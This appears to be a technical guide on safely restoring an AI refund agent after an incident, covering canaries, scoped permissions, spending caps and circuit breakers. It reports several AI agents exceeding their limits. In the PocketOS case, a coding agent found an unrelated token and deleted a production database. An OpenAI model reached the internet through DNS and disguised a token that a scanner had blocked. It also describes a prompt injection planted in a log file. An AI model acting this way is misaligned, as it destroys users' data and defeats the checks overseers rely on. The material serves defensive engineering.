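If traffic grows 2.7-fold every 7 days and the shop has 21 reports in total, a current rate of 3 reports a day gives U = 1 and a rate of 6 gives U = 2. This estimate is rough because there are so few reports, but a value near 2 is a good reason to stop expanding and look for shared data.

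Some effects appear only after the canary has ended. Google recommends running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes, and a refund takes longer than the agent's conversation about it. Customers who are refunded twice seldom complain, so if the shop discovers double payments only when it checks its month-end bank statement, a one-week canary could end without revealing that the repair had failed. Three weeks at full volume with ordinary timeouts would then cost $21,000. At 100 refunds a day, staff can compare every canary payment with the payment provider's records the next morning, which would be impractical at 2,000.

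A canary can also look good because it receives easy cases. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair faults in Microsoft's cloud network and resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help. An intake agent first decides whether an incident is within the system's abilities, and people handle the novel ones. Malik's scheme sensibly grants full autonomy only for approved categories of incident, but the 90% rate doesn't measure how the agents would do on the incidents they never receive.

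The shop would make this mistake if it gave the agent only single-item refunds under $30 and then let it handle everything. Operators who start with easy cases should restore permission only for those cases and run another canary when they add harder ones.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, released an update without a canary stage in July 2024 and crashed millions of computers. Its software runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the software in stages, starting with its own machines and then early adopters, but did not stage the smaller content updates that tell the software which suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike regarded these updates as configuration data, not code.

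At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a content update to all customers' Windows machines that were online and running a recent version of its software. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because many of the affected machines ran critical services. Withdrawing the update protected machines that came online later but did not repair those that had crashed.

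CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the update's format, which defined 21 input fields, and the software, which supplied only 20 values. When the new update required a check of the 21st value, the software read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed this because they used a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field, so the software never looked for one. CrowdStrike says it trusted the new update partly because four earlier updates of the same type had worked, but none of those had used the 21st field.

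A canary would very probably have caught the fault, because an affected machine crashed the next time Windows reported a certain common kind of event. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a typical 1% of the machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The usual argument against waiting, that a late security update leaves customers exposed, is weak here because this update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike has since added successive deployment rings, and after each one it waits and collects data before expanding further.

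An agent's operators can make the same distinction between code and configuration. They might put a new model through a canary, but update every copy at once when they edit the agent's instructions, a tool description or the refund policy it reads. Any of these edits can change what the agent does. A clean canary on last week's instructions is little evidence about this week's, just as a canary on CrowdStrike's four earlier updates would have passed without revealing the fault in the later one.

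### Keeping the agent fixed during the canary

Some agents also change themselves by rewriting their instructions or saving lessons to memory. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when to make such a change permanent. The procedure applies just as well to repairs that engineers make.

A change can pass through four states. It starts as a candidate, which is frozen so that nobody can modify it. It becomes audit-passed if it does well enough on fresh cases and meets mandatory requirements, such as restrictions on tools and data. In the canary state, it does real work within fixed bounds. It becomes committed, or permanent, only if it meets criteria that operators set before the canary began. A change that fails the audit goes no further, and if it fails the canary, operators contain it and restore the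 previous configuration.

After an incident, operators have to adapt this last step, because the previous configuration may be the one that caused the harm. If the canary fails, the shop should return the work to staff rather than to the old agent.

Under Lonkar's rule, the agent must not change itself during the canary, so that all the results describe the same agent. If the refund agent saves a new lesson about timeouts on Wednesday, the results from Monday and Tuesday describe a different agent. Lonkar would treat each new version as a new candidate, unless operators have a separately justified method for testing an agent that keeps learning. The shop could let the agent read its long-term memory but not write to it, and hold its proposed lessons for the next version. The shop also has to keep the same model version throughout, because a supplier's update would also change the agent.

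The drawback of freezing is that engineers who notice a minor fault on the sixth day must either leave it in place or fix it and start again. Even a fix that seems too small to matter is a reason to start again, since CrowdStrike's failure came from a single field.

Lonkar lists several ways to limit a canary besides its share of requests, including the users it reaches, the tools and data it can use, and its number of tool calls, running time and budget. For an agent that only reads and summarises, splitting the traffic may be enough. For one that changes records or triggers outside processes, Lonkar suggests that shadow mode or human approval may work better than live execution. The refund agent is in this second group, so the shop might have a person approve its first few hundred payments before starting an unsupervised canary.

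Lonkar tested only the statistical part of the audit, and only in a computer simulation. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns contained ten proposed changes, some beneficial and some harmful. When the automated evaluator greatly overrated the changes, a rule that relied on its scores alone accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns. A rule that first measured the overrating on separate cases accepted no harmful changes. But when those cases were unrepresentative, the same rule accepted a harmful change in every campaign. Lonkar did not run a canary or test a real agent, and describes both as future work.

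## Domain-scoped permissions: what the agent may touch

A canary limits how much of the work an agent handles, but not what it can do while handling it. Operators limit that by restricting the agent's scope, meaning the resources it can reach and the kinds of action it can take on them. A scope has four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it settles | A narrow scope for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
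| Resource | Which records, accounts or systems | Orders with an open refund request, and the refund account |
| Kind of action | Reading, drafting, changing, paying or deleting | Read orders and pay refunds, but delete nothing |
| Environment | A test copy or the live system | The payment service's test system |
| Duration | How long the permission lasts | Until the current request is closed |

Operators have to restrict all four, because an agent with read-only access to every customer record can still leak them, and an agent confined to one account can still empty it.

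Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder formalised it in 1975, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. In practice, an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares this to how companies give each employee role every permission it might ever need, because working out a new set for each task was never feasible. An agent's tasks, however, arrive as text, so a program can read each one and grant only the permissions that task needs.

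### Enforcing scope outside the model

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Every control must hold even if an attacker chooses all the agent's actions. The same assumption suits an agent returning after an incident, because its operators don't yet know whether the repair worked. The design has seven layers of technical controls, which also isolate the code an agent writes and detect attacks, among other things. Four of the controls relate most directly to scope.

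The agent has its own account instead of using an employee's. Operators can restrict or revoke that account without disturbing anyone else, and they can tell from the logs which actions were the agent's. When the agent works for a particular person, the system allows only actions that both the agent and that person have permission to take.

The agent's credentials are short-lived. A credential is a secret, such as a password or token, that identifies the caller to a system. If a token expires after an hour, a copy left in a file is useless the next day. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent never sees most credentials because the programs that run its tools hold them.

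An allowlist names the tools and internet addresses that the agent can use and blocks all others.

The fourth control is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks every call, including the values in it. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent has permission to change how many copies of a program are running. This is routine unless the agent sets the number to zero, so the gateway has to check the number as well as the name of the tool.

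The shop's gateway could refuse a second refund for any order number. This would stop the double refunds even if the repair had failed completely, as well as those caused by a customer asking once by chat and again by e-mail. Staff would have to handle the few orders that need two refunds. The check would not help customers whom an overcorrected agent fails to refund.

A gateway works best when each tool has a clear meaning, such as "pay refund". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that agents operating a computer, browser or phone don't fit this design well. If a gateway receives only a mouse click, it can't easily determine whether the click pays a refund. For these agents, operators have to rely more on restricting the account the agent logs in with.

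Instructions in a prompt are still worth writing because they prevent many pointless calls to the gateway. But the agent might not follow them, so operators can't rely on them when calculating the worst-case loss.

### Permission tiers by environment

Podala Narasimha sorts an agent's actions into four tiers and treats each tier differently depending on whether the agent is working in development (where engineers try things out), staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system), or production (the live system).

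| Tier | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft |
| Act (make a change) | Automatic | A person is notified | A person must approve |
| Destructive (delete) | A person must approve | A person must approve | Forbidden |

At the shop, reading an order is in the first tier, drafting a refund for staff to pay is in the second, paying the refund is in the third, and deleting a customer's account is in the fourth.

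Podala Narasimha supports this scheme by listing ten threats, judging which controls address each one, and walking through four imagined attacks. In one, an attacker plants an instruction in a log file telling any agent that reads it to shut down the shop's checkout. A separate agent with no power to act reads the log, the gateway rejects the shutdown, and Kubernetes would reject it if the gateway didn't. The paper reports no trial attacks on a working system and no measurements, such as figures for delays or blocked work.

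The paper's sample policies also have gaps. The one that makes Kubernetes refuse dangerous changes applies only to requests from the agents' own accounts, but in the paper's design, tool programs make these requests from their own accounts. An operator who copied the policy as printed would probably not get this check. Another sample blocks most internet traffic but lets the agent look up any domain name, and a model in training at OpenAI used DNS queries to reach the internet in September.

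Podala Narasimha calls the samples illustrative and warns that operators must test whether their policies agree. He proposes switching off the outer controls one at a time to see whether the next one stops the harmful action. Operators can run a simpler version of this test before each stage by trying every forbidden action with the agent's own credentials and confirming that each one fails.

### The order in which scope should return

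The agent should first regain permission for actions that are both reversible and local. An action is local if its effect stays in one place and no other program or person acts on it. A draft refund is both, because staff can discard it.

The shop might begin by letting the agent read orders with an open request and draft refunds. Next, it could let the agent pay refunds in the payment service's test system, which engineers can reset. Live payments would follow, but only first attempts, with staff handling every timeout. The shop would wait until after that to let the agent retry live payments, because that permission led to the incident. It might never let the agent edit the refund policy again, because the policy affects every customer at once.

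Read access comes early in this order because reading changes little, but a leak can't be undone. Podala Narasimha cites a rule of thumb that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to send information out or change something. The refund agent has to read customers' messages and order records, which meets the first two conditions, so the shop should block its outgoing connections before restoring even read access.

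Operators can restore permission for an action sooner if they make the action reversible. If the shop keeps deleted accounts for 30 days in a bin that the agent can't empty, a wrong deletion does much less harm because staff can recover the account.

Operators should also widen one dimension at a time, for the same reason that they run one canary at a time.

### Worst-case loss depends on what the agent can reach

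A list of permissions can badly understate what an agent can do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that permissions which look harmless one by one can combine into something dangerous. An agent that can't open a confidential file may be able to approve someone else's access to it, or write an instruction that a more powerful agent reads and follows.

To find the real bound, operators start with the agent's own permissions. They add every action that it could gain, or cause another program, agent or person to take, by using a permission already in the set. They repeat this until they find nothing new. The result is the agent's reach, and

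Worst-case loss = the greatest total harm from any sequence of actions within the agent's reach

Suppose the shop restores the refund agent without permission to pay. The agent can read orders, draft refunds and edit a settings file that holds the wording of its customer e-mails. The same file sets the largest refund that needs no approval, currently $0. Every night a payment program reads the file and pays every draft that staff have approved or that is within the limit. The refund account holds $150,000.

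On the permission list the agent can't pay anyone, so its worst-case loss appears to be $0. But it can take two permitted steps:

1. It edits the line from $0 to $1,000.
2. It drafts 150 refunds of $1,000 each.

That night the payment program pays out the whole $150,000, so permission to edit the file effectively lets the agent make payments. The agent doesn't need to be malicious to do this. If someone asks it to find out why refunds are stuck, raising the limit is an obvious way to get them moving.

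Checking each call separately doesn't reveal the problem, because the agent is allowed to take both steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines this pattern as semantic privilege escalation, where each call is authorized but their combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to allow. Suspending the agent that evening wouldn't help, because the payment program would still run. The shop has to move the approval limit into a file that the agent can't edit. A wrong draft can then cost the shop money only if staff approve it.

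Podala Narasimha describes the same weakness in some cloud services, where a label on an agent's account helps determine its cloud permissions. An agent that can edit its own part of the system could change the label to widen those permissions, so he gives control of the label to a different team.

It is difficult to find everything an agent can affect in a large company. Parisel cites a classic result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that it is generally hard to decide whether someone can acquire a given permission unless the system's rules are simple. He proposes mapping which agents can write something that others read, and tracing the paths between them. The map is deliberately cautious and may include paths that never carry any real influence. He illustrates the method with an invented company and has not tested it on a real one.

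The bound is reliable only if operators know every credential the agent can read and every program that acts on what it writes, the controls work as configured, and nobody connects a new program to the settings file during a stage.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment when a credential didn't work. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane says the deletion took nine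 seconds.

OpenAI's monitors took up to 15 minutes to flag the DNS incident in September, which is about 100 times as long. Even a much faster monitor would have had little evidence to act on, because the damage came from one valid request. Once Railway had accepted that request, stopping the agent would not have prevented the damage.

A narrower scope on any of the four dimensions could have prevented the deletion. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, so it needed no access to storage volumes (resource) and no power to delete them (kind of action). The agent was working in staging but could reach production (environment). The token was also long-lived, and the deletion would have failed if the token had expired (duration).

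PocketOS had written rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user asked for them. It didn't mention databases, although a person would probably have understood that it covered them. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main facts but not on who could have prevented the loss. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make it obvious which one to choose, and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens he lists restrict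 where the holder can act but not what it can do there. A token for managing production domains might therefore still have been able to delete production data. Only a separate login system for outside apps allows detailed permissions.

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he believed that three months of bookings were gone. His customers spent that Saturday serving renters without records. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway then restored everything from backups stored elsewhere, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. Crane hadn't known about the backups, so he couldn't have counted on them when deciding what the agent should be able to reach.

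Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours, as deletions made by hand on its website already were, and says it did so because of this incident (Railway, 2026). This is a large improvement, but a deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday still becomes permanent on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to the office on Monday.

A fixed set of tools doesn't help while a more powerful token is stored on the same disk. The PocketOS agent did its damage by leaving its intended tools and finding another way in. Abdelwahab also claims that the fixed set of actions in Railway's newer connection for AI tools keeps an agent that uses it from going rogue, which is too strong.

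### Does narrow scope make the agent useless?

Critics of narrow scope say that the agent will keep failing because it lacks permissions it needs, and that staff will then grant it everything to stop the failures. There is evidence for both claims.

Noyan tested how well a small language model can predict which permissions a task needs. He wrote 600 tasks for an invented company, labelled each with the permissions it required out of a possible 15, and trained the model on 500 of them. On the other 100, restricting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the unnecessary exposure, counting dangerous permissions more heavily, while predicting them for each task removed 84.4%. But at the setting Noyan recommends, 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. He had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this below 10% while remaining precise, and no version he tried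 did both. The 84.4% also somewhat overstates the benefit because it includes permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

After an incident, an agent that completes 79% of its tasks is a clear gain over a suspended agent that completes none, as long as the remaining tasks reach a person. The same 21% failure rate would be hard to accept in an agent that was working well. The refund agent should do much better, because it performs the same job 2,000 times a day and engineers can write its permission list from the logs. Restricting permissions reduces task completion most for general-purpose agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that their tasks vary widely and that they choose tools as they go, often picking one with more power than the task needs.

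At PocketOS, a broad exception arose because someone needed a token for a small job and the easiest one to create could delete everything. The remedy is to make narrow exceptions easier to get than broad ones. Operating systems have long done this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how the Unix command sudo gives a user extra privileges for a specific task without granting them permanently. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to one exact call, including its values, and lets it expire, so the agent can't reuse it for something else.

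Operators should also count how often the controls block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging controls by false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. If the shop's staff approve the same harmless request 30 times a week, they will soon stop reading it, so adding that one action to the agent's scope would be safer.

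A refusal can itself prompt an agent to search for a dangerous workaround. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token because its own credential had failed, and the OpenAI model disguised a token after a scanner had blocked it. Before narrowing an agent's scope, operators should therefore remove any stray credentials it could find and give it a simple way to pass a blocked task to a person. Podala Narasimha treats a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong sign of an attack. After an incident, it may equally mean that the agent is looking for a way around its new restrictions.

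## Spending and action limits

An agent with a narrow scope can still repeat a permitted action too often, so the shop also has to limit how much the refund agent pays, how often and for how long. The gateway would enforce these limits and keep its own ledger of payments that the agent can't edit.

| Limit | Example for the refund agent at 5% of the work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | No refund above $200 | Any number of smaller refunds |
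| Per period | $6,000 a day | The same amount again the next day |
| Per order or person | No more than the order's price | Errors spread over many orders |
| In total | $40,000 for a one-week stage | How fast the money leaves |
| Concurrent actions | Five payments in progress at once | A steady stream of wrong payments |
| Running time | Ten minutes per request | Anything the agent can do in ten minutes |

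These limits work best together. With only the $200 limit per refund, 750 refunds of that size would empty the shop's $150,000 refund account. With only the daily cap, a fault that went unnoticed for a week could lose the shop up to $42,000.

### Token buckets

A daily cap doesn't limit how fast the agent spends. The agent could pay out the whole $6,000 in its first few minutes. If the count resets at midnight, it could pay $6,000 just before midnight and another $6,000 just after.

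The token bucket algorithm limits both the speed and the size of a burst. The gateway keeps a balance, called the bucket, which refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each action takes something out, and if too little is left, the action has to wait or go to a person. (The tokens are units of allowance and have nothing to do with the word fragments that language models process.)

Suppose the refund agent's bucket holds at most $500 and refills at $250 an hour. Then

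Most the agent can pay in *t* hours = $500 + $250 × *t*

The agent can spend at most $750 in one hour, $1,500 in four hours and $6,500 in any 24 hours. If staff stop a misbehaving agent after an hour, the worst-case loss is $750, compared with $6,000 under the daily cap alone.

The agent normally pays out about $208 an hour, which is somewhat below the refill rate. But requests don't arrive evenly. If 20 customers ask for $50 each within an hour, a full bucket covers 15 of them, and the other five have to wait for up to another hour. A larger bucket would shorten the wait, but each dollar of added capacity would increase the possible loss by a dollar.

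### Why the daily cap misses the known fault

At the 5% stage, the agent normally pays 100 refunds a day, worth $5,000 in total. A daily cap of $6,000 leaves an extra 20% for busy days and limits the shop's loss to that amount, even if every payment is wrong.

But the cap would not stop the fault that caused the incident. With 10 double payments on a bad day, the agent pays $5,500, and it would have to make more than 20 to exceed the cap. The bucket doesn't help either, because the duplicates add only about $21 an hour. At full volume, a cap with the same 20% margin would have been $120,000 a day, and the original incident, at $110,000, would have stayed under it.

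Lowering the cap doesn't solve this. If refund requests arrive independently and each is for $50, a $5,250 cap would interrupt the agent on about 29% of ordinary days, compared with about 2% for the $6,000 cap. Staff would soon learn to raise the cap without looking for a fault.

A cap on each order fits the fault much better. If the gateway never lets refunds for an order exceed the order's price, it blocks a second full refund even on a day with few other refunds. The cap is more flexible than a ban on second refunds, because a customer with two faulty items can still receive two partial refunds. A smaller gap remains, because an agent issuing a $50 refund on a $200 order could pay it four times without exceeding the price. The gateway should therefore also allow only one payment for each approved request.

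### Reserving the money before paying it

The cap on each order works only if the gateway counts attempted payments as well as confirmed ones. If it counted only confirmed payments, its total would still be $0 when the agent retried after a timeout, and it would allow the second payment.

To prevent this, the gateway has to reserve the money before it sends the payment:

1. It subtracts $50 from what remains for the order and for the day, in one step that no other request can interrupt.
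2. It sends the payment.
3. If the payment provider confirms the payment, the gateway records the $50 as spent. If there is proof that the payment never started, it releases the $50. If there is no answer, it keeps the money reserved.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a control system for agents that follows this procedure. It distinguishes a check, which only rejects actions that don't fit the budget, from a reservation, which sets aside the most an action could use. When the outcome is unclear, the system counts that maximum as used unless it has a better measurement, and it never treats a timeout or crash as proof that nothing happened.

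Some customers would have to wait for their refunds. On a bad day the agent would have 10 reserved refunds still unconfirmed, and if half of those payments never went through, five customers would get nothing until someone checked the payments. Stopping every double payment is worth that delay.

Reservations also prevent simultaneous requests from exceeding the cap. Suppose the agent has paid $5,950 of its $6,000 daily cap when three $50 refunds arrive together. If the gateway checks all three before recording any of them, each appears to fit, and the day's total becomes $6,100. Without reservations, if up to *n* payments of at most *m* dollars each can be in progress at once, they can exceed the cap by up to (*n* − 1) × *m* dollars, or $800 for five payments with a $200 limit on each.

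In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested three agents that shared a cap of 60 units on model costs, with each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent tried to make a call costing 23 units. When the agents only checked the balance first, all three calls went through, and they spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. When they reserved the cost of each call first, they never exceeded the cap in 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the overspending happens but not how often it would occur in practice.

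The reserving agents did less work because only one of the three could run. Each had to reserve 31 units for a call that would cost 23, and two reservations didn't fit under the cap. The price of a model call depends on how much the model writes, so the caller has to reserve a cautious estimate. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. Estimating is even harder for models that write hidden reasoning, because the caller may have no reliable maximum to reserve. Refunds avoid this problem, since the shop knows the exact amount before it pays.

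### When the cost is known too late

Many cost limits for agents check spending only after each call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a malicious tool returns a long but plausible text and suggests another step. The agent keeps the text in its history, so its operator pays for the model to process it again on every later call. If each returned text has the same length, the total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

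The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal one. One defence was a cost cap of $0.05, $0.10 or $0.50, which blocks further calls once spending exceeds it but can't reverse the call that exceeded it. In a test designed to stay below the other defences' thresholds for as long as possible, spending reached $0.105 against a $0.10 cap.

If a spending cap is checked only after each action, an agent can exceed it by nearly the full cost of the last action, which can be far more than the cap itself. For example, a purchasing agent with a $10,000 budget could spend $9,900 and then place an order for $50,000. Operators who can't reserve the cost of each action in advance therefore also need a per-action limit, and they should add that limit to the cap when they calculate the worst-case loss.

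### Counting the wrong thing

Khan also collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents cost more to run than their users intended. The overruns don't include payments to outsiders. The incidents come from public bug reports in 21 software projects. The largest cost one user about $2,150, and another user spent $235 in four days.

The catalogue also includes 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of all 110 entries, and the refund agent also failed by retrying. The group sizes are rough because the two people who sorted the entries agreed only moderately on the mechanism, though they agreed much better on whether an entry was a confirmed incident.

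The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan selected projects partly because they had reported budget problems, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The sample covers only popular projects with public reports in English, so it leaves out closed commercial products. He later looked at 20 projects chosen by popularity and found possible cases in 12, though only one person assessed them. This is good evidence that overruns happen in many independently built systems. He also notes that nothing prevented the overrun before a user had paid in any of the cases, but a collection of overruns would contain few prevented ones anyway.

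Some of the limits that developers use count steps or turns instead of money. Khan tested five existing tools on a task that kept retrying, with a cap of two cents, and all five exceeded it in every one of 30 runs. Three of them limited steps or turns, and in a related test such limits let spending exceed a cap of about half a cent by up to 1,395%. The other two tracked the cost but checked it only after each call. A tool that Khan built himself, which reserves the estimated cost before each call, never exceeded the cap. He also reports that a four-line counter using the same estimates did equally well for a single agent, so the benefit seems to come from reserving, which other developers can easily copy.

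A limit that counts the right thing can still fail if each agent has a separate budget. If the shop runs ten copies of its agent and gives each a daily cap of $6,000, it could lose up to $60,000 a day. An agent that can start helper agents could also increase its total budget by starting more of them. The system in *Agent libOS* prevents this by charging each action to the agent that takes it and to every agent above it, so helpers can't spend more than their parent has left. The shop's cap on each order should also include refunds paid by staff, or the agent and an employee could each refund the same order in full.

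### Harm without a price

Deleting PocketOS's database cost nothing, so a spending cap would not have stopped it. To limit this kind of harm, operators need to count something closer to the damage, such as records deleted, customer files opened or messages sent to one person. At the 5% stage, the refund agent needs the records of about 100 customers a day. If the gateway lets it open the records of no more than 150 customers a day, a leak in one day exposes at most 150 customers instead of everyone in the database. A limit on the number of actions doesn't help when even one would do intolerable harm, because any limit that lets the agent work must allow at least one.

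Some harm lowers an agent's spending, so a spending cap doesn't stop it. For example, an overcorrected agent might leave customers unpaid. To catch this, the shop needs a control that reacts to errors, such as a circuit breaker.

### Caps that interrupt good work

A limit that stops harmful work can also stop useful work. Zhang and colleagues tried a limit of five consecutive rounds of tool use, and it interrupted all 60 of the legitimate 8-to-12-step jobs they tested. An attacker can also use a limit to stop the service. Someone who files enough false refund claims could use up the refund agent's $6,000 by noon, leaving genuine customers to wait. A limit per person makes this harder, though it won't stop someone with many accounts.

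One solution is to release the budget in parts as the agent completes verified work. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 24 tasks with a fixed budget of $0.10, and they completed 13. In a second run, the budget could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16, but only when a program outside the agent confirmed that it had reached a milestone. The agents then completed 22. The experiment didn't include a fixed budget of $0.16, so part of the improvement may come from the larger budget. It also used only one model.

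The shop could apply the idea to payments by limiting the total value of unchecked payments. The agent might pay up to $2,000, or about 40 refunds, and then stop until staff compare those payments with the payment provider's records. If the repair had failed, the first 40 payments on a bad day would include three or four double payments. Staff would find the fault after the shop had lost at most about $200, instead of $500 for the full day. The most the agent could lose between checks would fall from $6,000 to $2,000. This takes two or three checks a day at the 5% stage, but would take about 50 at full volume, so the shop would then have to automate the comparison or accept a larger unchecked amount.

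### Running time and the banks' restrictions

Several large and mid-sized US banks have begun to restrict how long their own AI agents can keep working, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). They did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, although no bank had suffered such an incident. A fuller version of the report, Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, adds that banks are limiting how much work an agent can do, to reduce cost and possible damage.

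Each of these two claims rests on one unnamed source. Without figures or the banks' names, readers cannot judge how strict the limits are or whether they have prevented anything. The banks are also testing backup processes for work such as loan processing and fraud detection, because shutting down an agent can disrupt operations. The shop needs a similar but smaller backup process, because staff have to take over whenever the refund agent reaches a cap.

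Limits on running time are most useful against failures that develop slowly. The OpenAI model that posted its results to GitHub spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, so a 30-minute limit might have stopped it if it couldn't save its notes and continue in a new session. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so no practical time limit would have prevented it.

When time runs out, the harness should block new actions but let a payment already in progress finish. If it shuts everything down just after the refund agent has sent $50, the result might not be recorded, and the next agent on the case won't know whether the payment went through, just as if it had timed out. The gateway's ledger still has the $50 reserved, so that agent can't pay it again.

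## Circuit breakers: stopping the agent automatically

A circuit breaker compares a measurement, such as the number of double payments, with a threshold that operators chose in advance. When the measurement reaches the threshold (the trigger), the breaker blocks further actions without waiting for anyone to decide.

Software engineers know the pattern mainly from Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007), which took the name from household wiring. The names of the breaker's states also come from wiring and can sound backwards, because a closed circuit lets current through and an open one doesn't.

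### Closed, open and half-open

Engineers normally use a breaker when a program depends on a service that may stop responding. Without a breaker, the program keeps calling the failed service, waits for each call to time out, and adds to the load the service must handle when it comes back.

In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe a breaker for coding agents that share one account with a language-model provider. They built it after connection failures stopped three of the 11 agents they were running at once. Their system passes the agents' requests to the provider and moves between three states.

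| State | What happens to a request | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes to the provider | At least half of the last 20 requests fail |
| Open | The system rejects it immediately | 10 seconds pass |
| Half-open | One test request, the probe, goes through | Success closes the circuit, and failure opens it again |

The system also has a gentler control that halves the limit on simultaneous requests when a request fails or replies become slow, then raises it in small steps once replies are fast. In tests with a simulated provider, when ten or more agents competed for access, 72% to 100% of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0% to 18% of agents using the system.

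Automatic retrying of failed requests turned out to be the most important component, ahead of both of these controls. Retrying is safe when the request only asks a model for text, because a repeated request costs little. But the refund agent caused its incident by retrying payments, so an operator who copied the whole design for payments would recreate the original fault.

### Why this design fails for a wrong refund

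Agyemang and colleagues' breaker counts failed requests, so it doesn't count a double payment, because the duplicate request succeeds. On a bad day, 10% of the refund agent's payment requests time out, far below the breaker's 50% threshold. If the timeouts are independent, the chance that at least 10 of any 20 requests time out is about 7 in a million. The second payment usually goes through, which slightly lowers the measured error rate.

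Suppose the shop changes the trigger to three double payments but keeps the 10-second wait and the single probe. An unavailable service may well recover within seconds, but a fault in the agent remains until engineers fix it. On a bad day, the probe has a 90% chance of not timing out, so it usually succeeds and the breaker closes. The agent then works for about 22 minutes, makes three more double payments and stops for another 10 seconds. Over a day, the shop would still lose about $9,900, compared with $10,000 without a breaker.

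The shop can use two breakers. One sits between the gateway and the payment service and closes by itself after an outage. The other stops the agent when the agent does something wrong, and stays open until a person closes it.

### A bad day at full volume

Suppose the repair has failed, the agent handles all 2,000 refunds a day again, and 10% of payment requests time out. Suppose also that the gateway doesn't cap refunds for each order, so only the breaker limits the loss. The agent pays twice on one in every ten requests, so a breaker set to trip at three double payments stops it after about 30 requests and $150 in double payments.

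This assumes that the shop learns of each double payment immediately. If it has to wait two hours for the payment provider's records, the agent keeps working during those two hours:

Expected loss = threshold × harm per error + wrong actions per hour × harm per error × hours of delay

The agent makes about 8.3 double payments an hour, so the two-hour delay adds about $833 and brings the total to $983. Lowering the threshold from three double payments to one would save $100, while shortening the delay to 15 minutes would save about $729. Operators who want a better breaker should therefore usually start by getting the data faster.

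The expected loss of $983 is small compared with the $30,000 the shop lost in the incident, but if every refund were wrong, the shop could lose about $8,500 before the agent stopped, even at the agent's normal pace. It could lose more if the agent worked faster, so the breaker limits the worst-case loss only if the rate and size of payments are also capped.

The breaker also has to suit the stage. An agent given 5% of the work takes about seven hours to handle 30 requests, so the same threshold allows the same $150 loss but takes much longer to reveal the fault. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) define a level of autonomy by the tools the agent may use and the checks it can't bypass. By that definition, changing a trigger changes the agent's authority as much as adding a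 tool does. They also find that the evidence is much less complete for agents that make changes than for those that only read and diagnose, so operators will probably have to work out most thresholds themselves.

### What should trip the breaker

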